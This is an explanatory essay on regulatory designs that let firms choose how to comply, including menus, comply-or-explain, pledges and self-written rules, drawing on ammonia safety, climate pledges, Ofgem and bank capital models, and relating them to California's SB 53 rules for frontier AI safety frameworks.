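# Letting Regulated Parties Choose Their Own Compliance Route, and What Follows for Frontier AI

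## What it means to let a regulated party choose its compliance route

Regulators usually tell a party what it must do, but in some fields they leave part of that decision to the party. They may offer it a list of acceptable methods, let it depart from a code if it publicly explains why, ask it to declare its own target, or hold it to a rule that it wrote. A party's compliance route is the way it meets, or claims to meet, a regulatory aim, and all these designs give the party some choice of route. Banking supervisors, stock exchanges, climate negotiators and industrial safety agencies have used such designs for years, and in 2025 California adopted one for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The main question about these designs is whether standards rise over time as the parties learn from one another, or settle at the weakest option on offer.

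### One ammonia depot, five designs

Farm suppliers store anhydrous ammonia, a fertiliser, as a liquid under pressure and pump it through hoses into wheeled "nurse tanks" for use in the field. If it escapes, it turns into a toxic gas. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which an employee pulled a nurse tank away from a storage installation with the hoses still attached. The loading pipes had no excess flow valves, which close automatically when liquid flows too fast, and about four tons of ammonia escaped. A truck driver and a customer went to hospital, where the customer died.

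The public aim is that a torn hose should not empty the tank. Suppose a regulator wants a particular depot to meet it.

Under a fixed rule, the regulator specifies the equipment. The depot must fit a stated type of excess flow valve on every loading pipe and inspect it at stated intervals, and an inspector can check both in a short visit. The federal standard that OSHA (2014) applies to the design, construction, location and operation of ammonia systems contains many such rules.

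A menu is a list of routes that the regulator writes and the depot picks from. The regulator might accept a shut-off that staff can trigger from a distance, a coupling that seals itself when a hose pulls free, or the excess flow valve. Construction firms in the United States already have this kind of choice in how they protect workers from silica dust. OSHA's *Silica, Crystalline* explains that an employer can use the dust controls that the agency lists, or can measure its workers' exposure and decide which controls will keep it under the legal limit. Either way, the employer must have a written plan for controlling exposure, which is part of the floor, the minimum that every permitted route must reach.

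Under comply or explain, a code recommends the excess flow valve, but the depot may leave it out if it publishes its reasons. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a duty of this kind to its chemical accident rules in 2024. A plant that declines certain recommendations from its own hazard analysis, such as those on loss of power or the siting of equipment, must report why. The rules cover distributors of farm chemicals, so the depot could well fall under them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to undo much of the 2024 rule, and the law firm Williams Mullen lists the duty to report reasons among the parts that would be removed.

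Under pledge and review, the depot sets its own target. It might promise to halve its leaks within five years and publish its figures. When the period ends, the regulator or the other depots compare what each depot promised with what it did, and each sets its next target. A depot that aims low is not fined, so the only pressure on it comes from being compared with the others.

Under the last design, the self-authored rule, the depot writes its own procedure for moving ammonia, such as having a second worker check the hoses before any vehicle leaves, and must then follow it. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a strict version in which every company writes rules for its own circumstances, an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, and the law punishes breaches. Operators of British offshore oil and gas installations work under a similar system. Each has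 a safety case, a document explaining why its installation is safe and how the operator will keep it safe. The UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* oblige the operator to follow the safety procedures in that document. Prosecutors can charge an operator that does not, but it has a defence if following the procedure would have been against the interests of health and safety and there was no time to revise the document.

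### Who writes, who picks, who judges

The depot handles the same chemical in all five cases. The cases differ in who writes the obligation, who picks the route, and who judges whether the chosen route, explanation or target is good enough.

| Design | Who writes the obligation | Who picks the route | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| Menu | Regulator, for every option | The party, from the list | Regulator |
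| Comply or explain | The body that issues the code | The party, which follows the code or departs from it | Whoever reads the explanation, often investors |
| Pledge and review | The party sets the target; an agreement or regulator sets the timetable | The party | Peers and the public, at each review |
| Self-authored rule | The party | The party | A regulator if the law provides for one; otherwise the party itself |

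The last column is the most important because two schemes can differ only there. For example, two depots could adopt the same hose procedure word for word. If an agency can reject one depot's text and prosecute lapses, while only the manager ever checks at the other, the procedures will probably have different effects on a busy afternoon.

Real schemes also mix the designs. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which applies to companies on the main London market, is a comply-or-explain code that contains a menu. A board should hear from its workforce through a director appointed from the staff, a formal advisory panel, or a non-executive director given that task. A board that uses none of these should explain what it does instead and why it thinks that works. Stock market rules require the company to give reasons for departing from the code, but the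 Council leaves it to investors to judge those reasons. The silica rule is also a mixture, since an employer that rejects the listed controls must meet a numerical limit instead.

### Neighbouring arrangements

Purely voluntary promises, such as a depot's website statement that safety comes first, fall outside the typology. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of an American study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, reserves the word "regulation" for binding commands and excludes guidelines and statements of aspiration. Comply or explain partly fits that definition, because firms need not follow the code but must explain any departure from it. Voluntary schemes can still change behaviour. According to the UK Government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, the threat of state action can push firms to regulate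 themselves, although monitoring without an explicit threat may improve outcomes more. Concern for reputation helps only where the people whose opinion matters to the firm know of the scheme and think well of it.

If a firm writes a rule for itself and no state enforces it, the rule is legally voluntary. It still counts here as a self-authored rule if it is public and specific enough for an outsider to catch the firm breaking it.

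Outcome-based rules are easier to confuse with the five designs because they also give the firm freedom. An example is the actual federal rule on torn ammonia hoses. OSHA notes that the rule does not specify where the safety devices must go and requires only that, once installed, they stop the container from emptying if a hose breaks. A depot under this rule can choose its hardware but not how much protection to provide, which a depot that makes a pledge decides for itself.

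The National Academies warn that regulators use the label "performance-based" both for rules that demand a result and for rules that demand a management process. They put safety cases and Braithwaite's scheme in the second group. The EPA calls its accident rules "performance-based", reasoning that owners and operators are best placed to know their own hazards, but the core of those rules is a command to analyse hazards and manage them. A rule that demands a management process requires a firm to study its risks, write a plan and revise it, but need not limit the risk that remains. The regulator then has to decide what a good plan looks like, and Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, found considerable ambiguity about what "good management" means.

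Choosing one's regulator is a different kind of freedom. If the depot moves across a state line to escape a strict inspector, it changes both who writes the rule and who judges compliance. Some governments invite such moves. Research at Northeastern University on how countries' rules affect one another describes a competitive mode, in which states use regulation to set themselves apart when competing for capital. California's AI law offers a similar option, but the state still controls the minimum standard and judges compliance. Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AI companies must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company may instead declare that it will follow a federal reporting standard, but only one that the Office has designated as equivalent or stricter. If the company then falls short of the federal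 standard, it has broken California law.

### Why regulators offer choice, and why people distrust it

The usual argument for letting firms choose is that they know their own operations better than the regulator does. Braithwaite visited the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where head office normally sent three inspectors, unannounced, twice a year for more than a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A regulator with so little contact is likely to write detailed rules for a plant he hardly knows. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in an earlier paper on *Management-Based Regulation*, describe the remedy as shifting discretion from the regulator to the firm.

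Firms also differ. OSHA expects the choice in its silica rule to be especially useful to small employers. Braithwaite, drawing on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, argues that as a uniform standard tightens, more firms find it cheaper to risk the penalty than to comply, and past some point further tightening lowers the performance of the industry as a whole. That point comes sooner for a firm with an old plant than for one about to build, so different rules for different firms could protect the public better than one rule for all. Techniques also change. The California legislature expected even its law's definitions to become outdated, and told a state department to reassess them every year from 2027.

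The case against choice is mostly about money. Federal rules require an ammonia site to have either an easily accessible shower or a 50-gallon drum of water for emergencies. Asmark's *Anhydrous Ammonia*, a compliance guide, lists beside this rule an industry standard of a shower and a plumbed eyewash unit, or at least 150 gallons of clean water. A depot that considers only cost will buy the 50-gallon drum, and if its competitors do the same, the drum becomes the standard in practice. Larger sums are at stake in the EPA's 2026 proposal, which the agency estimates would save industry roughly $240 million a year, about $169 million of it in spending on safer technologies.

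Braithwaite favoured letting companies write their own rules, but he conceded that while they may be more capable than the state of regulating themselves, they are not necessarily more willing. A voluntary programme will stop the violations that cost the company money and some that make no financial difference to it, but managers will commonly ignore advice to go further. He proposed requiring the company's compliance director to report to the agency whenever management overruled the compliance staff, with criminal liability for failing to do so.

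These two arguments lead to opposite forecasts. If knowledge and learning dominate, we should expect standards to rise over successive rounds and not fall back, whereas if cost dominates, we should expect parties to move over time to the least demanding route allowed.

### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. California needed a definition that a court could apply, so SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including those used in any later modification by the developer. The heavier duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics worry companies will stay just below these thresholds. Doing so would avoid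 the regime altogether, which is different from choosing a route within it.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from a single event or chain of events. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The figure of 50 was a political choice, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths.

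A safety framework is a developer's document setting out how it will assess and limit such risks. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection, and safeguards, which are the protections themselves. For example, a framework might state that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen (the threshold), the company will not release the model until it has added filters that block such requests and tightened security around the model's weights (the safeguards). The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief could copy them.

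SB 53 works like the depot's hose procedure on a larger scale. Major developers had written and published frameworks before any American law required them to, and SB 53 now obliges large developers to have one, publish it and comply with it. The law lists topics the framework must address, such as thresholds, outside assessment and cybersecurity, but lets the developer decide where a threshold lies and which safeguards are enough. The Assembly's analysts noted that the earlier draft also prescribed no particular standards for the companies' plans.

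Few AI frameworks have been in force for long, so evidence about how they work over time has to come partly from older schemes. The comparison includes corporate governance codes because British companies have been explaining their departures from one since 1992, long enough to see whether explanations get better or worse. It includes national climate pledges because governments set their own targets under the Paris Agreement of 2015 and no higher authority can impose stricter ones, and AI developers in different countries are in the same position. It includes AI frameworks because the developer writes the obligation, chooses how to meet it and, outside the few places with a law like California's, usually judges whether it has done so.

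## How to tell an upward ratchet from a downward drift

In an upward ratchet, standards rise over successive rounds and do not fall back. A round runs from one declaration, explanation or review to the next. Many improvements that look impressive at first do not qualify because they do not last, as when a depot checks its hoses carefully for a year after an accident and then returns to its old habits.

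In a downward drift, parties move over time to the least demanding route allowed. This can happen without anyone weakening a rule. For example, if a menu offers three kinds of shut-off and depots gradually abandon the two better ones because they cost more, protection falls even though the menu hasn't changed.

The parties may also converge on a middling norm, as the weak ones improve and the strong ones relax. The table gives invented scores for how well four depots protect against torn hoses, with the floor at 20.

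| | Depot A | Depot B | Depot C | Depot D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| After an upward ratchet | 40 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| After a downward drift | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| After convergence on a middling norm | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

Under the middling norm the average is unchanged, but depot A has more than doubled its score and depot D has lost almost a third of its score. The public is safer if most accidents happen at the worst depots, but if the other depots used to learn new methods from depot D, the change may leave them worse off later. Convergence is also hard to predict. Holzinger and Knill, in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, reviewed research on why countries' policies grow alike and concluded that scholars knew the main causes but little about when those causes produce convergence.

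### Commitments, conduct and outcomes

People who say that standards have risen may mean that the commitments have become more demanding, that the parties behave more carefully, or that less harm occurs. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose that in 2030 a group of ammonia depots pledges to cut hose accidents by 20% within five years, and in 2035 it pledges a further cut of 50%. The commitment is now stronger. Over the same period the staff, who are short of time, go from checking the hoses before 95% of departures to checking before 80%, so conduct is worse. Accidents fall from ten a year to six, but the depots also fill fewer nurse tanks, down from 10,000 a year to 5,000, because local farmers have switched to another fertiliser. The accident rate has therefore risen from 1 to 1.2 per thousand tanks, although with so few accidents the difference could be due to chance.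 Anyone who read only the pledges and the accident count would report an upward ratchet.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, used a laboratory game to measure group targets, individual pledges and actual contributions separately. Students in groups of five made these choices in that order, contributing poker chips to avoid losing €20 each. A group that gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips was certain to lose the money, and beyond 50 the risk fell steadily to zero. In some versions the players also graded one another, from 1 for "very good" to 6 for "insufficient".

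In every version, the average target exceeded the average pledge, which exceeded the average contribution. Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. It raised contributions most when the players graded each other at the very end. Those players gave 19% more than players without grading, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and their average risk of the loss was 62%, compared with 84% without grading. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little.

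Parties can also keep their pledges without achieving much. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) had groups of three choose how much to produce, knowing that higher total production raised everyone's risk of losing the round's earnings. Participants could pledge a ceiling on their own production, and in some versions they paid a fine for each unit above it. Most joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but they had set the ceilings so high that production did not fall, with or without fines.

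The same suspicion applies to treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally comply well with international agreements, but argued that this is often because states write agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. The compliance rate measures how well conduct matches commitments, so it can be perfect even if neither improves.

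### Trends that mislead

Even a careful series of measurements can show a trend that the scheme did not cause. The simplest cause is a change in membership. If three firms score 40, 60 and 80, their average is 60. It rises to 70 if the weakest firm leaves, or falls to 50 if a newcomer scoring 20 joins instead, even though no firm's own score has changed. Following the same firms from round to round removes this problem, but it can hide the risk from a firm that has left the scheme and is still operating and still dangerous.

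Technology may also become cheaper. Japan's Top Runner programme regulates the energy use of appliances. It generally requires products sold in a future target year to be at least as efficient as the best product on sale when the regulator sets the standard. The official Evaluation Standard Subcommittee reported that the average consumption of conventional televisions fell from 140 kilowatt-hours a year in 1997 to 104 in 2003, a bigger improvement than it had expected. This could mean that the programme worked very well or that the target was easy.

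Later figures have the same ambiguity. Amano and Ohashi (2018) report in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* that the average television in their data used 192 kilowatt-hours a year in 2008 and 92 in 2011, just before a new standard took effect. Over those three years, the average price also fell by almost half, thin panels were replacing cathode ray tubes, and the average screen became about three inches smaller. Isolating the rule's effect requires an estimate of what manufacturers would have sold without it.

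Changes in wording can make a commitment look weaker or stronger than it is. A depot that replaces "we will always ensure safe transfers" with "a second worker will check the hoses before every departure" seems to promise less, but outsiders can now check whether it keeps its promise. Another depot might expand a one-page procedure to thirty pages without adding any duties. A reader can test a revision, including one to an AI safety framework, by looking for an action that one version allows and the other forbids.

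### What could push standards up or down

The best-known explanation for falling standards is the race to the bottom, in which firms or governments competing for the same business cut their standards in turn, for fear of losing customers or investment to a laxer rival. In a race to the top, competition rewards strictness, for instance because customers pay for it or because a large market's strict rules spread to other places. Scholars call this spread the California effect, after environmental standards that began in that state. In both kinds of race the parties respond to each other, but standards can drift down without that. Depots might all settle on the 50-gallon water drum, for example, without reacting to one another. If they were racing, depots would lower their standards after a competitor did, and those with no nearby competitor would keep theirs.

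Parties may also copy the laxest among them because they resent doing more than their share. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, gave each member of a four-person group 100 units of money in each of five rounds. Every unit put into a common pool paid half a unit to each of the four, so contributing benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. Average contributions fell from 46.4 in the first round to 11.1 in the last. People who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by 17.2 on average, whereas people who had given less raised theirs by only 6.2. When people adjust this way, the group converges below its starting average.

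Vague wording makes a fall easier because a party can do less without breaking its commitment, and its peers may not notice.

Comparison with peers is supposed to have the opposite effect, by embarrassing those who do little. Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments, however, and concluded that peer evaluation has a mildly positive effect or none, and that any effect fades with time and is weaker than that of financial penalties. In one of those experiments, participants gave more when they could express disapproval, but the chance to express only approval made no difference.

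An audience that can punish, such as investors who sell their shares or a regulator that imposes fines, should have more influence. In the experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed, penalties large enough to make free-riding unprofitable raised contributions significantly, while smaller ones had mixed results. The fines they tested themselves failed because participants could avoid them by pledging little or not joining.

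Learning could raise standards too. If one depot tries a self-sealing coupling and finds that it saves money on repairs, others might copy it. Parties can also learn whether to trust each other. When Gallier and colleagues split each round's decision into five smaller ones, average contributions rose from 31.5 to 59.5, because people could risk a little, see what the others did, and then risk more.

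The most direct way to prevent downward drift is a rule against regression, which forbids a party to do less than it did before. The Paris Agreement contains a version for national climate pledges. Such a rule gives parties a reason to make their first commitments weak, even though it seems to guarantee an upward ratchet.

### Why a firm may hide how well it can do

A ratchet lets things move only one way, so in everyday speech "ratcheting up" suggests steady progress. Economists use "ratchet effect" to describe nearly the opposite, where parties hold back today because good performance will raise tomorrow's requirement. The idea comes from studies of centrally planned economies, where planners based next year's production target on this year's output and factory managers learned not to produce too much. Martin Weitzman modelled the problem in 1980, assuming that the planner commits in advance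 to a rule for revising targets.

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983, published as a journal article in 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole dropped the assumption that planners commit themselves, because they thought real planners seldom do. In their model, a firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner does not. The planner announces a reward for output, watches what the firm produces, and then sets a new reward for a second period. If a productive firm works at its best, it reveals its high productivity, and the planner can then set terms that leave it no surplus. If it imitates an unproductive firm, it gives up some profit now but keeps a surplus later, because the planner must still offer terms that an unproductive firm could accept.

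Let C be the profit that the productive firm gives up now by hiding its productivity, and δ the weight it puts on the second period. Let S(v) be its later surplus if the planner assigns probability v to the firm being unproductive. This surplus grows with v. The firm reveals itself if C is at least δS(1), where S(1) is what it would gain by fooling the planner completely. It hides if C is no more than δS(v₁), where v₁ is the planner's initial belief. Between those values it hides some of the time. To find out what the firm can do, the planner can raise C by paying more for output in the first period.

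The planner would do better to commit to a revision procedure from the start. Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why it may be unable to do so. Its promise may not be credible, a successor may not feel bound by it, and a plan that covers every contingency is hard to write. They note that an efficient regulated firm faces the same problem when the regulator keeps lowering its permitted price.

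In a pledge-and-review scheme, for example, suppose a firm can declare a safety level of either 60 or 80. Declaring 80 earns it 5 more this year than declaring 60, perhaps through a contract with a cautious customer. If 80 then becomes the firm's floor, staying there costs it 4 more in each of the next two years. The total is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, so the firm declares 60, although without the floor it would have declared 80.

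The result depends on the details of the rule. If the floor lasted only one year, the total would be 5 − 4 = 1 and the firm would declare 80. It would also declare 80 if it thought there was only an even chance that anyone would enforce the floor, since the expected cost would then be 4. A rule with uncertain enforcement may attract bolder opening pledges, but it is less likely to hold firms to them. If the firm's 80 also became the floor for its competitors, and their extra costs were worth 2 a year to it, the total would be −3 + 4 = 1, and the firm would gain by pushing the standard up.

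Laboratory groups behave much as the example predicts. In one version of their game, Gallier and colleagues required each contribution to be at least as large as the previous one. Opening contributions averaged 20.9 under this rule and 46.4 under free choice. By the last round, they had risen to 35.6 under the rule and fallen to 11.1 under free choice. Over all five rounds, the averages were 28.7 with the rule and 31.5 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the upward trend alone would have made the rule look more successful than it was. People seem to have started low mainly because they feared exploitation, since they could not respond to free-riders by lowering their own contributions.

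Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, found a worse result in a related game, where rules against regression reduced total contributions. They cite two earlier experiments in which upward-only pledges helped, but there participants could keep raising their pledges within a round and each new round started afresh, so a generous pledge never increased a later obligation. A formal ban on regression may also be less necessary than it seems. In an online experiment modelled on the Paris pledges, Gallier, Kesternich and colleagues (2017) found people reluctant to fall below the existing level even when free to do so. However, that reluctance did not prevent the collapse under free choice in the 2024 game.

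Firms in real markets also hold back. Amano and Ohashi simulated how television makers would have behaved under other rules and concluded that holding back was common before the regulator set the 2012 standard. Comparing efficiency before and after such a standard tends to overstate the programme's effect, because the starting point was artificially low. Amano and Ohashi found no sign that any firm had an incentive to push the standard up at its rivals' expense, although Amano (2016), an earlier version of *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, had expected this of firms with a cost advantage. They also recall that American carmakers in the 1970s insisted they could not meet new emission limits. Two months after the EPA agreed to extend the deadlines, a major manufacturer announced that it had a way to meet the limits.

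The effect is not universal. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found that it was strong in a simulated labour market without competition and nearly disappeared once they introduced competition. A worker whose employer punishes high output can perhaps go elsewhere, but a television maker cannot sell its best model in Japan under a different regulator. *The Ratchet Effect*, based on surveys from 2011 to 2019, confirms that companies raise managers' targets after good performance, but the managers who had done well found their next targets easier. This was strongest where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the argument that a planner gains by committing itself.

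### What to look for in a real scheme

A scheme can support a claim that standards have risen only if its commitments are specific enough to compare between rounds and someone other than the regulated party records what that party does. Harm should be measured relative to the amount of activity, and the figures should follow the same parties over several rounds, with those that joined or left reported separately. Evaluators should also estimate what would have happened without the scheme, using similar firms outside it or the trend before it began. The years just before the scheme are a poor baseline if parties knew it was coming.

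Whether to expect commitments to rise depends largely on the judge and the floor. A judge who can penalise only broken promises gives parties a reason to promise less, so it matters whether the judge can also reject a weak target. A floor that parties cannot lower themselves limits how far commitments can drift down. Frequent reviews let parties move in small steps. The scheme should also make clear in advance how performance in one round will affect the next round's requirement, and who will bear the burden. If the burden falls mainly on the party that did well, one would expect even parties that could do much more to start with low commitments and raise them in small, regular steps.

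## Menus of options and why they can sort firms or fail

A firm that expects good performance to bring tougher targets has a reason to hide how capable it is. A regulator can sometimes avoid this problem by offering a menu of options, with terms set so that a capable firm does best under one and a less capable firm under another. Each firm's choice then reveals how capable it is. Economists call this screening. Motor insurers screen drivers by offering a cheaper policy to those who agree to pay the first part of any claim themselves, because careful drivers are more likely to accept.

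David Baron and Roger Myerson applied the idea to regulated monopolies in 1982. In their model the regulator does not know the firm's costs, so a low-cost firm can claim to have high costs and charge a higher price. The regulator responds with a schedule of prices and subsidies under which the low-cost firm earns more by telling the truth. This leaves that firm some extra profit, which the regulator keeps small by making the terms for high-cost firms worse than they would otherwise be. In 1986 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole considered a regulator who can see what a firm spends but not how hard it tried to save. Their regulator offers a range of contracts, from which a firm that expects low costs takes a fixed budget and keeps what it saves, while a firm that expects high costs prefers a contract that reimburses much of its spending.

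Such a menu has to meet two conditions. The first, participation, is that every firm the regulator wants to keep in business prefers at least one option to closing down. The second, incentive compatibility, is that each type of firm does at least as well with the option meant for it as it would by taking another option or cheating.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety regulator offers two routes. A firm can follow a prescriptive rule, which costs any firm 10, or use its own method and pay 3 for an independent audit. Running the method costs an able firm 5 and a less able firm 12. A dishonest firm can also submit a sham, which is paperwork for a method it does not use. The sham costs 1 to write and 3 to audit. There is a 50% chance that the auditor exposes it and the regulator fines the firm 20, so its expected cost is 1 + 3 + (0.5 × 20) = 14.

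| Route | Able firm, with audit and fine | Less able firm, with audit and fine | Able firm, no audit or fine | Less able firm, no audit or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Own method | 8 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| Sham method | 14 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

With the audit and the fine in place, the able firm honestly uses its own method at a cost of 8, and the less able firm follows the rule at a cost of 10. The menu saves the able firm 2, and the public loses nothing if the firm's method protects people as well as the rule does. Both firms take part as long as the activity is worth more than 8 to the able firm and more than 10 to the less able firm. If the regulator removes the audit and the fine, both firms choose the sham at a cost of 1.

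If weaker enforcement cuts the chance of exposure from 50% to 25%, the sham costs 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The able firm still prefers its own method, but the less able firm now prefers the sham to the rule. So as enforcement weakens, the firms least able to run their own method are the first to claim they have one. The regulator sees both firms on the same route and may conclude that the industry has become more capable.

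Having to pay for an audit does not by itself deter shams. If auditors never expose shams, a sham costs 4 and both firms choose it. An expensive audit can also defeat the purpose of the menu, since the able firm goes back to the rule if the audit costs more than 5. Finally, the firm must be able to pay the fine. If paying 8 would bankrupt it, a fine of 20 costs it only 8. At a 50% chance of exposure, the sham then costs 4 plus an expected fine of 4, which is less than the rule.

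### Ofgem's matrix

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, offered a menu to the companies that run electricity and gas networks. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem decides in advance how much each may spend over several years and recover from customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the difference. The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem, explains that this gives companies a reason to exaggerate their costs.

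Ofgem's answer was the Information Quality Incentive. Ofgem compared each company's spending forecast with its own estimate of efficient spending, which it scaled to 100. A company with a lower forecast kept more of any saving and bore more of any overspend. Its share was 65% for a forecast of 90 and 50% for a forecast of 120. The spending allowance gave Ofgem's estimate a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%. Ofgem also paid a bonus for a low forecast and charged a penalty for a high one. The table shows a company's total gain or loss under the matrix that Ofgem applied to local electricity networks in 2014.

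| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 |

In every row, the company does best if it forecast what it went on to spend, so the matrix is incentive-compatible. Without the bonus and penalty, a company that expected to spend 100 would have gained more from forecasting 130 than from an honest forecast. In every column, the company does better by spending less.

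Problems began when Ofgem changed the system's terms. It had said that a company that forecast 100 and spent 100 would receive no bonus. After the companies had submitted their plans, Ofgem reduced its estimates of efficient spending, mainly because it expected lower input prices and larger savings from smart grids. None of the companies still under assessment met the new estimates, so none would have earned a bonus. Ofgem then moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9, which cost consumers about £290 million.

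British Gas, which brought the appeal, argued that the change could not improve plans that Ofgem already had, and that companies would expect the same leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would have less reason to forecast well if the regulator could wipe out their rewards afterwards. The Competition and Markets Authority decided that Ofgem was not wrong to make some adjustment, and treated its size as a separate question. It noted that changing the break-even point makes every company better or worse off by the same amount, so an honest forecast still pays best. But it also noted that unexpected changes can damage a regulator's credibility in later rounds. This is the commitment problem from the theory of the ratchet effect, and it means that a menu gets truthful choices from firms only if they believe its terms will hold.

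By 2018 Ofgem doubted the matrix. *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of Ofgem workshop slides, reports that in three sectors more than halfway through their price controls, companies had systematically forecast more than they now expected to spend. The gas distribution matrix penalised exaggeration only slightly. A company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received £12.1 million, £0.3 million less than if it had forecast accurately.

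The matrix also relied on companies being unable to influence Ofgem's estimate, but Ofgem based that estimate partly on comparing their submissions. Under the electricity matrix above, a company that expects to spend 100 but forecasts 110 loses 0.2. If its forecast also helped push Ofgem's estimate up by 1%, it would gain about 0.6, more than enough to make the exaggeration worthwhile.

Some of the underspending had other causes. Ofgem accepted that part of it could be real efficiency. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), a consultants' study, points to the replacement of iron gas mains. The safety regulator had given the gas networks more discretion over this work, but Ofgem had based the networks' allowances on the earlier, more expensive approach. The networks could therefore have forecast in good faith and still spent well below their allowances.

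Ofgem considered a steeper matrix, which would have raised the cost of the same £20 million exaggeration from £0.3 million to £2 million. However, a fairly small disagreement about costs could then have brought a severe penalty. For the next control on local electricity networks, Oxera (2020), a consultancy, lists two proposals that rely less on companies sorting themselves. Ofgem would reward high-quality and ambitious business plans directly, and it would set each company's share of savings based on its own confidence in the cost estimates. In an illustration from the 2018 workshop, Ofgem can check 600 of a planned 1,000 for itself. The company keeps half of any saving on that part and nothing on the rest, so its overall share is 30%. A company therefore gets strong incentives where the regulator can check its costs, whatever it says about itself.

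### Banks that estimate their own risk

In banking, a menu helps determine how large a loss a big bank can survive. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The required amount is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. For example, a loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50% counts as 50. If the requirement is 8%, the bank needs capital of 4 for that loan.

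The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree common standards, created the menu in Basel II. Under its standard approach, the rules set the risk weights, such as 100% for an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Supervisors must approve the bank's models before it can use them to calculate its capital.

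Germany introduced this choice in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in its data chose to use their own models, but these banks accounted for about half of the loans. As in the worked example, the costly route attracted the firms best able to use it, since only the largest banks could afford to build the models and get them certified. In return, they got slightly lower capital requirements on average.

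The menu had an audit but no clear equivalent of the fine. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) observes that there was no specified penalty for a model that performed poorly. The banks' models were real, unlike the sham in the example. But a bank could hold less capital by making its estimates a little too optimistic, and a supervisor who checked one model at a time would struggle to prove it.

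Behn and colleagues could test for this because supervisors approved the models gradually. For several years, one bank's loan to a company might fall under its own approved model while another bank's loan to the same company was still under the standard approach. Both banks had to estimate the company's probability of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Using the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012, the researchers found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they counted towards capital. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

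The averages for the 45 banks show that the low estimates were also inaccurate.

| | Loans still under the standard approach | Loans under the bank's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the true risk, although the researchers could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of the loans under their own models. About €24 billion of that relates to the quarter of loans with the lowest estimated default probabilities, which averaged 0.06%, while the actual default rate was 0.53%. The capital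 formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital there.

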